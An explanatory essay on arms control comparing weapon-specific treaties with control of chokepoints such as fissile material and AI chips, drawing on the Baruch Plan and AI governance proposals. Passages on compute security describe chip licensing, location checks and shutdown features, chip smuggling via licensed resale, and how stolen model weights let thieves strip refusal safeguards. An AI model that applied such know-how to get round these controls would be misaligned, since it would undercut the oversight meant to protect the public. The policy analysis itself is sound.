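# Controlling chokepoints or negotiating separate treaties: two strategies for limiting new weapons

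## Arms control, chokepoints and how agreements end

States can limit new weapons by negotiating a separate agreement on each one, as they have done for anti-personnel mines and for lasers built to blind soldiers. They can also control the few things that many weapons depend on, as they do with plutonium and highly enriched uranium, since nobody can build a nuclear bomb without one or the other. While new weapons arrive slowly, governments can do some of each without choosing between them. The choice becomes urgent once research starts to yield many new weapons within a few years, because diplomats must then either negotiate many treaties or find and control whatever the new weapons have in common.

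A *weapon-specific agreement* bans or limits one kind of weapon, or one use of it. *Chokepoint control* limits weapons by guarding an input, facility or activity that many weapons need and few actors control. Either strategy can fail, and the question is which carries less risk of failure.

### The stages at which arms control can act

The best-known definition of arms control comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, who proposed it in 1961. As cited by Chyba (2020) in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, it covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. Even a telephone hotline between two capitals counts under this definition. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define arms control more narrowly as agreements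 between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of a weapon.

Treaties can limit weapons at different stages, from inputs to use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 applies before a weapon exists. It forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to states without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The convention against anti-personnel mines covers development by forbidding members to design new mines, though the underlying technology stays open to everyone. The naval treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936 limited production by restricting the warships that the great powers could build. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped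 deployment at 1,550 nuclear warheads on 700 missiles and bombers for each side. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covers only use, forbidding poison gas in war but leaving states free to own it.

A limit early in the production of a weapon restricts a state more than a late one. A state with no fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) cannot build a warhead, whereas a state under a cap on deployed warheads can keep more in storage. But early limits also affect civilian life. A ban on firing gas shells does not affect factories, while a rule about uranium affects the whole nuclear power industry, because uranium is *dual use*, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. This may be one reason why input controls came late. Lamberth and Scharre observe that European powers signed treaties on bullets, gas, aircraft, submarines and warships between 1868 and 1936,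 but that none of these treaties was meant to limit the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine.

### What makes a chokepoint

Whether guarding an input will limit a weapon depends on whether the weapon requires that input, whether few actors control it, and whether somebody would notice if some of it were diverted or a hidden plant began producing it. These three tests are a working definition, and an input can pass one but fail another.

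Fissile material comes closest to passing all three. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* describes plutonium and highly enriched uranium as the essential materials in nuclear weapons, and their production as the hardest step in making one. Because this difficulty keeps the number of producers small, the Office of Technology Assessment judged in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study for the US Congress, that export controls had a better chance against nuclear weapons than against any other weapon of mass destruction. It expected little from them against biological weapons, since food and drug manufacturers everywhere use the equipment that grows germs. Chemical weapons fell in between, because controls could make nerve agents more expensive and harder to produce in quantity but would probably not stop a determined state.

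The same study also lists the industrial level of the country seeking the weapon among the factors that decide whether controls work, along with the general availability of the goods, cooperation among suppliers, and enforcement. So an input can be a chokepoint for one country but only a nuisance for another that has the engineers to make it at home.

The usual candidate for a chokepoint in AI is *compute*, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, most of which comes from specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that leading AI systems need a great deal of compute and that four properties make it governable. It is detectable, because large data centres are hard to hide. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure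 their performance. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating key steps in making the chips. This is the nearest published parallel to the three tests, and it fits them fairly well. Excludability and concentration bear on who controls the input, while detectability and quantifiability bear on whether anyone would notice a diversion.

Sastry and colleagues contrast chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can copy at almost no cost. The contrast matters most for *model weights*, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. A company can control secret weights as tightly as a state controls plutonium, but a single theft or a decision to publish can end that control permanently. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)*, a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear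 technology, reports that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel, and that chips, which give off no radiation, are harder to detect than uranium.

A *covert programme* is a weapons or AI project hidden from other states or inspectors. It is an activity, not an input, but it matters here because a state that wants to get around a guarded chokepoint must either smuggle what it needs or build its own supply in secret. The control's effectiveness then depends entirely on the chance of finding the project in time.

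### What separates the two strategies

States can control chokepoints through treaties as well as export bans, and have often done so. The export rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is one example, and part of the Chemical Weapons Convention is another. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the convention bans the transfer of precursors, the chemicals from which weapons agents are made, to states outside it, and that its inspections also serve as a check on where exported chemicals ended up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* proposes a similar treaty for AI chips.

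Exporting states can also impose a restriction without the consent of the states it binds, which is called *supplier control*. For example, the American rules of October 2022 barred the sale of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations. Strictly, supplier control falls outside Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control, because the potential enemy does not cooperate. Suppliers can restrict finished weapons as well as inputs. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement, they limit the export of certain finished missiles. Lamberth and Scharre conclude from the historical record that legal status makes little difference to whether arms control succeeds. In their view, states comply mostly because they fear that rivals will answer a violation in kind.

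The two strategies differ in what states control and how many agreements they must negotiate. Suppose twenty new weapons depend on the same two inputs. Separate treaties would require twenty negotiations, each with its own definitions and methods of *verification* (checking that the other parties comply). Controlling the inputs would require two negotiations. This advantage disappears if each weapon needs a different input.

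One chokepoint agreement is not necessarily easier to negotiate than several separate treaties. In 1993 the United Nations General Assembly endorsed, without a dissenting vote, the negotiation of a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. The treaty would be an almost pure chokepoint agreement, but it still does not exist. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Pakistan, with China's backing, has for years used procedural objections to block discussion of it at the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum for such talks. A rule that affects every warhead a state might build gives that state a strong reason to refuse it.

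### How agreements end

*Breakdown* means the end of an agreement's restraining effect, whatever becomes of the text. It comes about in five ways:

- A party withdraws lawfully. The United States and Russia both left the Open Skies treaty, one of several losses that a policy brief from the Stimson Center lists; it had let members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory.
- A party suspends its participation without leaving. Russia did this to New START in February 2023.
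- The agreement expires and nothing replaces it. New START ran out in February 2026.
- A party cheats seriously. The Soviet Union violated the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, a case cited in the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*.
- New technology makes the agreement irrelevant. Before the First World War the European powers outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany broke no rule, technically, when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915.

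New START appears twice in the list because agreements can fail in stages. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) describes those stages. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Three years later Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not allow American inspectors into its nuclear sites. Before the treaty expired, he offered to observe its limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer. The day after it expired, the Kremlin said that both sides saw the need for talks as soon as possible. Ten months later, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that no negotiations were under way. A summit of the American, Russian and Chinese leaders in November had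 produced only a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks. Anyone counting breakdowns has to choose a date for this one, and the choice is not obvious because inspections stopped years before the limits expired.

Chokepoint controls can fail in corresponding ways. A supplier can decide to sell the controlled input after all, a buyer can smuggle it, or an engineer can find a method that doesn't need it.

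### Why AI sharpens the choice

Artificial intelligence is a possible source of many new weapons and also something that states might guard. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". It says this could lead to cyberweapons that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure, new kinds of drone, sensors that reveal submarines, and missile defences good enough to prevent retaliation. *AI and International Security* (2026), by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI, contains a table of similar possibilities, including stealth coatings, quantum magnetometers, code-breaking and denser batteries. These technologies share no material that states could control as they control uranium, but they might share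 the AI that helped to develop them.

The argument also depends on speed. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI raising the rate of progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, and warn that no institution is ready for "a century of military science occurring every decade". Chyba had already asked whether some technologies move too fast for states to negotiate rules about them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles took almost seven years to negotiate, by the Stimson Center's count. If research moved ten times faster, talks of that length would span about seventy years of progress at the old pace.

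AI has sped up research in some fields, but a tenfold rate of progress across military science is still hypothetical. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues reported that AI outperformed people at predicting some experimental results and had brought breakthroughs in areas where human effort had stalled. They judged that the case for a large effect on science was growing stronger daily, but they found very few measurements of the overall effect. They also quote the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who fear that good predictions from wrong theories could keep a field stuck. Discoveries also have to be turned into weapons that armed forces can use. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends less on the technology than on how well armed forces absorb it.

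Restricting access to AI itself is difficult because it has both civilian and military uses. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity and think an attempt to contain it is unlikely to succeed, because too many people have it and too many governments would have to agree. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep high-end chips and the weights of the most advanced models away from terrorists and small pariah states. These positions only partly conflict, since the first concerns AI in general and the second only its most capable and expensive part. The remaining disagreement is about how long that part will stay scarce. Pruet and colleagues note that few countries produce frontier models, but that many groups are not far behind.

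The chokepoint strategy also suits AI chips less well than uranium, because AI may help to invent a weapon without being part of it. Every nuclear warhead contains fissile material, so a state that loses its supply can build no more warheads once its stocks run out. But once AI has helped to design a weapon, a factory may be able to produce it without advanced chips. In that case, chip controls would have to work before the design exists.

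## The case for controlling a few chokepoints

The Acheson–Lilienthal report made the first detailed case for guarding inputs in March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima. The American government had asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of a public electricity agency, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied the physics. The other three came from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. Dean Acheson, a senior official, oversaw their work.

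### Why the consultants rejected a ban with inspectors

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the consultants Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began with the obvious idea of an international ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, but unanimously rejected it within weeks. One technical reason was that producing atomic power and producing bomb material involve largely the same work. If states own the mines and reactors and merely promise not to build bombs, an inspector at a plutonium reactor needs to know what the owner will do with the plutonium, but sees much the same thing whether or not the owner is honest.

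The consultants gave more weight to national rivalry, which they called "the heart of the difficulty". A state that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme. Inspections would do little to calm such fears, because every visit would call the host's good faith into question. Inspections would also be hard to staff. By one estimate, a single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to watch the workers as well as the meters, and the consultants doubted that able people would take such a dreary job. They also pointed out that inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

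Uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction, and geologists believed that rich deposits formed only under special conditions. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could produce material for bombs, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. States and companies could continue safer activities, such as making medical isotopes and running small research reactors.

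Because only the authority could lawfully open a uranium mine, any other mine would be a warning sign, and inspectors would not need to determine its purpose. The consultants also planned for the possibility that a government would seize the authority's plants on its territory. They wanted the plants spread among countries so that other governments would have similar ones within reach.

Even so, the consultants wanted some control at every stage from ore to weapon because, they wrote, outside control at any one point would be too unreliable to be the only safeguard. Their line between safe and dangerous activities also depended partly on "denaturing", which meant treating plutonium or uranium so that it would work in a reactor but not in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, write that this is not technically possible, although people at the time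 believed it was. However, the consultants expected the line to move and gave the authority the job of redrawing it.

### How the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations. Before presenting it, Baruch changed the plan to guarantee that violators would be punished, with no Security Council veto to protect them. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he also returned mining and refining to private industry and insisted that a survey of Soviet resources come first. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end, so it could abandon the process halfway and lose little, after the Soviet Union had already revealed where its uranium was.

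Baruch spoke on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed, in effect, a weapon-specific agreement. All parties would renounce atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time, and the proposal included no international inspection.

Neither government made concessions over the following six months, according to the US Department of Energy's official history, *Negotiating International Control*. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report on 30 December that included Baruch's ban on the veto. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council.

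A fairer plan might have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgement, four decades later, that Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning several causes would each have been enough. The episode is therefore good evidence that distrustful rivals find such a bargain hard to reach, but it cannot show how well the controls would have worked.

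In *A forerunner of the NPT?*, Goldschmidt recalls a second Soviet proposal, from June 1947, which accepted periodic international inspection of mines and nuclear plants but left them in national hands. It still required the ban on weapons to take effect first. Goldschmidt, then scientific adviser to the French delegation, helped write the statement rejecting it. He and the other Western experts were so convinced of the merits of international ownership that they would not negotiate on anything less. He later called this "the better being the enemy of the good". Twenty years after the proposal, the Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted much the same kind of inspection, and by 1986 it had 127 members without nuclear weapons.

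Goldschmidt doubts that any agreement could have come in time to prevent the Soviet bomb, but he thinks serious talks might have led to an early treaty that left two nuclear powers with small arsenals. If he is right, the supporters of complete control helped prevent partial control.

### Chokepoints for AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to revive the Baruch Plan, because they expect any project that seeks a monopoly over advanced AI to provoke attacks from rivals. They treat great powers and terrorists as separate problems. Great powers would restrain one another through the threat of sabotage, which the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that raced for dominance would have to expect others to disable its data centres. Terrorists and other rogue actors are less predictable, so states must limit what they can do, and the paper proposes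 controlling chokepoints mainly for that purpose.

*Compute security* is meant to stop rogue actors from acquiring enough advanced chips to build or run dangerous models. Under this proposal, governments would treat these chips like enriched uranium and know where each one is. A seller would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officers would visit data centres to compare the declared stock with what was there, helped by tamper-evident cameras of a kind already used in nuclear verification. They would also check that owners had disposed of chips they declared obsolete and had not quietly resold them.

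Software built into the chips could help reduce smuggling. A chip can estimate its position from the delay of signals exchanged with several known places, accurately enough to show whether it is in the right country. It could shut down if someone had smuggled it abroad or if its owner failed to renew a periodic authorisation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

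*Information security* protects model weights from well-funded terrorist groups and from employees who might publish them out of conviction. Companies would restrict access and watch for insider threats, while governments would help them vet staff and warn them about hackers' methods. The authors do not think American companies can keep their weights from a rival superpower. They argue that trying would take years and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most of these firms. They worry more about publication, which is irreversible, so they also propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist.

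*AI security* deals with people who use a model through the company that runs it. Just as firms that make DNA to order can screen requests and refuse those for known pathogens, AI companies can train models to decline requests for help with weapons, filter questions and answers, and check who their customers are before giving, say, a virologist fuller access. These safeguards are meant to stop malicious customers who don't have the model's weights. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards, so screening protects the public only while the weights stay secret.

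*Superintelligence Strategy* clearly draws on nuclear history, and it is not unusual in doing so. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. She selected them because they use the nuclear precedent, so her review shows how authors use it but not what share of the field does. Control of inputs recurs in two of her four groups of works, those on security strategy and those on international agreements. Several authors focus on chips because they think software is too hard to verify. Few want to copy a nuclear institution exactly, and most of the works that discuss an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI also stress how badly the model fits. Hatz thinks nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk and international security, whereas the European Union's AI Act draws on product safety law.

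What these proposals take from 1946, then, is mostly a way of reasoning. It contains four separate arguments, and they are not equally strong.

### Covering weapons that nobody has invented

Controlling an input that weapons need could let states limit a weapon before anyone has designed it. This is useful when nobody can predict the next weapon, because negotiators have to describe a weapon to ban it. For this to work, all the weapons in question, known and unknown, must need the same input, and officials must be able to deny or monitor that input without knowing what a buyer would build.

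Controlling a chokepoint can limit weapons that experts don't foresee, such as the hydrogen bomb. In 1946 Barnard and colleagues thought that nobody would reproduce the sun's nuclear reactions on earth in the foreseeable future. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb six years later. A treaty that listed only the bomb designs of 1946 would have missed it, but controls on uranium would have covered it, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off.

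The main objection is that the first premise may fail, because scientists might find a substitute for the input or, as with AI chips, the finished weapon might not need it. To prepare for substitutes, the consultants wanted the authority to do its own research so that it would be the first to learn of any new material. They also argued that adding a material to a working system would be much easier than creating the system. This is a reasonable answer for substitutes that are also scarce. But the consultants admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, and a weapon that AI designs but ordinary industry produces is closer to that case.

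The AI version has another gap, because the nonproliferation measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* place few limits on the great powers, the states most able to turn AI into new weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that the threat of sabotage stops a dangerous project before it produces anything. That may be true, but then deterrence would be stopping the project, rather than control of a chokepoint. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals covered in Hatz's review, comes closer to a chokepoint agreement among states. Its members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and restrict non-members' access to essential inputs.

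### Having fewer agreements that can fail

Every agreement can fail during negotiation, at ratification or after a later change of government. Controlling a few shared inputs takes fewer agreements than banning weapons one by one, so there should be fewer failures. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this argument when they call the challenges of AI too broad for "piecemeal measures", though they do not count treaties.

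A chokepoint agreement restricts more than a treaty on a single weapon does. A government loses little by giving up blinding lasers, but it has much more reason to refuse or evade a limit on uranium, as the stalled treaty on fissile material suggests. If a broad agreement collapses, the limits on every weapon it covered also end. Having fewer agreements therefore reduces risk only if each broad one is not much more likely to fail than the narrow ones it replaces.

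Supporters can answer that a good design limits the damage from a failure. Barnard and colleagues required that any plan leave a country such as the United States relatively secure if the plan failed, and they meant to ensure this by spreading plants among countries. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on layers of protection, so that one failure does not undo the rest. Supporters can also point out that Gromyko's narrower treaty did no better than Baruch's plan in 1946. But relying on layers somewhat weakens the original argument for controlling only a few points, because somebody has to keep the licences, inspections, chip features, staff vetting and customer checks all working.

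### Counting objects instead of judging intentions

Of the four arguments, this one has the most support among the authors Hatz reviews. Inspectors can check a limit only if they have something to observe. Chips and uranium take up space and come from identifiable suppliers, whereas anyone can copy software and nobody can see an intention. States should therefore put limits on the physical objects. Baker, one of the authors reviewed, studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification and concluded that the difficulties of verifying an AI treaty might be manageable if its limits applied to hardware and governments developed the methods in advance.

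However, an inspector can know where a chip is without knowing what its owner is doing with it. Under the 1946 consultants' plan, inspectors could treat an unauthorised uranium mine as a warning because no lawful mines would be in national hands. An international monopoly over compute, which Hatz's review mentions, might restore that advantage. But *Superintelligence Strategy* would leave chips with companies and states, which use them for many legal purposes. Inspectors in data centres would therefore have to detect the misuse of a lawful operation, a task that Barnard and colleagues thought hopeless.

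Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could require special permission before their owner connected them in large numbers or switched them from running models to training them. They also suggest that an AI system could examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project complied, which would protect commercial and military secrets, though they describe such inspections as speculative. Even without inspections, the number of chips an actor has limits what it can do. That limit is useful against a terrorist group with very few chips, but much less so against a state that lawfully owns a million.

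### Acting before a treaty exists

A treaty needs the consent of the states it limits, which takes time to get. When a handful of countries supply an input to a weapon, their governments can restrict it under existing laws. If the danger arrives before states can agree on a treaty, supplier controls are the only ones available in time. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point about chip licensing. They think the United States could introduce it quickly because the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, already has much of what it would need. They cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls on nuclear, chemical and biological goods.

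But states that lose access may build their own supply. Goldschmidt describes how the US Congress, while diplomats were still discussing international control, passed an Atomic Energy Act in July 1946 that cut off nuclear cooperation with other countries, including Britain, a wartime partner. The following January the British government secretly decided to make its own nuclear weapons. In Goldschmidt's view, the act pushed other countries towards independent programmes, the opposite of what the Acheson–Lilienthal report had intended. Restrictions can also make a later treaty harder to reach. According to Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and they warn that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

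Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rivals can share an interest in keeping dangerous materials from third parties. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons because neither government wanted terrorists to have them. They argue that if the United States guarded its AI chips, China might do likewise. This argument is persuasive for controls aimed at terrorists, whom both governments fear, but less so for controls aimed at China. Their own example of smuggling is a shipment of chips that reaches Singapore under a valid licence and then goes on to China.

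## The case for separate agreements on each weapon

The other strategy is to negotiate limits on each weapon separately. Its supporters can draw on a long record of attempts to restrain weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) collected examples from ancient India to the present and asked why some had worked. They think a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, but that states may be able to limit particular uses. Humanitarian disarmament groups, which oppose weapons because of the harm they do to people, also want rules on specific weapons. The Arms Control Association comes to the subject through nuclear weapons. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, its director, Daryl Kimball (2026), warned that a more dangerous era lies ahead without new restraints.

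These supporters do not necessarily reject control of inputs. Scharre and Lamberth themselves suggest export controls on key points in the chip supply chain.

### Why some limits hold

Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control succeeds when states want a limit and are able to keep it. Whether they want it depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against its perceived horribleness, which includes the injuries it causes, its danger to civilians, and any threat it poses to political order or to stability between rivals.

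Military value matters most in whether states give up a weapon. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, yet states have mostly given up gas and kept the bomb, because the bomb is uniquely effective. Gas is useful too, since even the threat of it makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which hamper their breathing and aim. But most states decided that this advantage did not outweigh the suffering and the risk that an enemy would retaliate with gas.

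Whether states can keep a limit depends partly on how clear it is, and a rule such as "no gas" leaves little to argue about. Armed forces must also be able to obey the rule under fire. Maritime law once required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a submarine on the surface was vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships, and the restraint did not last. States also need some way to see whether their rivals are complying. A limit is easier to keep when only a few states have to agree to it. The American and Soviet missile treaties worked for a time despite their complicated rules, partly because they had only two parties and applied in peacetime.

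Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control and judge each in a few words. Sorted into groups, their verdicts look like this:

| Verdict | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, or largely so | 24 | Chemical weapons (1993), blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines (1997) |
| Mixed or partial success | 5 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| Short-lived | 3 | Naval limits of 1922–1936, bombs dropped from balloons |
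| Collapsed | 3 | Missile defences, intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, gas-filled projectiles (1899), bombing of undefended cities |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows in ancient India |

Excluding the unknowns, almost three in five attempts succeeded. This shows that weapons bans are not always futile, but it does not give the odds for a new weapon. The table covers only weapons that somebody tried to control, and Scharre and Lamberth say that states usually compete without any limits. Some of the successes were also easy because few governments badly wanted weapons on the moon or in Antarctica. One successful entry covers the whole series of agreements on American and Russian nuclear arsenals up to New START, which has since expired.

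The table also does not show that agreements on particular weapons do better than controls on supply. Four of its entries concern limits on proliferation, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Australia Group, and none of them is a failure.

Five of the six failed agreements left some use of the weapon legal. Medieval popes forbade crossbows only against Christians, and the 1899 rule on gas covered only projectiles. The sixth, a proposed ban on submarines, never came into force. This fits Scharre and Lamberth's finding that complete bans generally last longer than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. For example, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities until 1940, when German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz.

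### Weapons with no scarce input

Chokepoint control works only when a weapon depends on something scarce, and many new weapons may not. Cyberweapons are software, and so is the part of a drone that picks its targets. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, calls technologies of this kind "omni-use" because they have so many military, civilian and private applications. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons do not rely on AI at all. Even perfect control of AI chips would not limit those weapons.

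For weapons like these, a rule about the weapon itself may be the only rule available. Such a rule can leave the underlying technology unrestricted, as the early limits on aircraft and submarines did. Scharre and Lamberth think those limits failed for other reasons, such as weak air defences.

But the lack of a scarce input also makes a treaty harder, because nearly every country has to accept a limit on a weapon that almost any of them can build. Scharre and Lamberth list the number of states needed as one of the main obstacles to success. Armed groups and criminals also don't sign treaties, and the UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could reach them unless states prohibit such weapons. A ban could help by discouraging armies from ordering these weapons in large numbers, but it would not stop someone from assembling one from commercial parts.

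### Narrow rules and suitable checks

A narrow agreement lets negotiators choose a verification method that suits the weapon. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspection rules, perhaps because governments could watch each other building battleships. The first American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles relied on each side's own satellites. Chemical weapons are easier to make in secret, so the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspectors. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions require only that countries be open about destroying their stockpiles.

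Limits on AI weapons are hard to verify because software determines what the weapons can do, and outsiders cannot see it. A bomb that chooses its own target can look just like one that does not, and a government could change the software after inspectors left. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting something outsiders can see. If states feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War negotiators did much the same when they banned whole classes of missile, not just those with nuclear warheads. But this broader rule would also forbid remotely piloted drones that few people object to and that armies find very useful, and Lamberth and Scharre themselves say that states resist giving up useful weapons.

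Agreements on particular weapons also leave most civilian activity alone. The 1899 declaration bans expanding bullets in war, but police forces use them. The ban on blinding lasers allows even soldiers to use lasers that temporarily dazzle an enemy.

Lamberth and Scharre think, however, that a limit on the technology itself could work for the most capable AI models. Training one takes so many chips that restricting access to them would be effective even if some got past the controls. So the case for narrow rules is strongest for weapons that run on ordinary hardware.

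### Banning a purpose

Negotiating on one weapon at a time would be unworkable if every new nerve agent needed its own treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this with a *general-purpose criterion*, which bans toxic chemicals according to what people intend to do with them. The convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently. Every such chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose.

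A waterworks can therefore keep tonnes of chlorine, but an army that puts chlorine in a shell has made a chemical weapon. Releasing the gas from a canister would also break the rule, so the loophole that Germany used at Ypres no longer exists. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 similarly bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification.

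Project Ploughshares notes that the definition of chemical weapons continues to apply as new chemical capabilities appear. If an AI system designed an unknown nerve agent, making it for use in war would already be illegal. Twenty new poisons would need no new treaties, so chokepoint control would save far fewer negotiations than it seems to. The ban on blinding lasers also avoids technical detail. It sets no limit on a laser's power and forbids only lasers designed to blind people permanently.

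A general-purpose criterion lets a treaty on chemical weapons cover any future chemical weapon, but not a better submarine sensor. Violations are also hard to catch, because an inspector who finds an unfamiliar compound in a laboratory has to work out why it is there. A similar problem led the consultants of 1946 to reject inspections of national nuclear plants. Project Ploughshares names the lack of required verification, and the poor compliance that resulted, as a core weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention.

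### States that do not sign

Supplier controls stop working once a state can make the goods itself. A ban may still influence that state, even if it never signs, by stigmatizing the weapon. Project Ploughshares gives the example of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The United States, China and Russia all produced them and stayed out of the 2008 convention banning them, but as of the group's 2021 research, the United States had used them only once since its 2003 invasion of Iraq.

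The war in Ukraine has weakened that example. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both armies fired cluster munitions, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's. These events better fit the argument of Scharre and Lamberth, who put more weight on fear of retaliation than on foreign disapproval. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which one side's violation of the rules almost always led the other to violate them too. Stigma may have more effect in peacetime, when governments are deciding which weapons to buy.

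### When one agreement fails

If each weapon has its own agreement, losing one agreement should leave the others in force. Scharre and Lamberth's table gives this argument some support, though they do not make it themselves. The limits on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles collapsed, while the bans on nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed survived. A failed agreement can even lead to a stronger one. Project Ploughshares describes how a weak 1980 protocol on mines left campaigners and many governments convinced that they needed a complete ban, which they obtained in 1997.

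Most of the surviving agreements, though, covered weapons that nobody was eager to deploy, so they might have lasted anyway. The failures were also related. Scharre and Lamberth attribute all three collapses to the world having become multipolar, with more than two powers that mattered. They also think that one successful treaty makes the next more likely. If so, a failure could make the next treaty less likely. Separate agreements protect better against a defect in a single treaty, such as a bad definition, than against a general decline in relations between the great powers.

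### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons should be a good test of this strategy. States adopted it in 1980 as a framework to which they could add a protocol for each weapon, and they have done so for mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. They have spent more than a decade discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets after a person has activated them, so the operator may not know exactly what they will hit, or when and where.

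In 2016 the members set up a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The next review conference failed to agree on rules, and Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* blamed Russian and American opposition in particular. In 2023 the members asked the group to report by 2026, but gave it only ten days of meetings a year and required it to work by consensus, which Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) criticised. Any one of the convention's 128 parties can therefore block a decision. Some have prevented debate altogether by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025).

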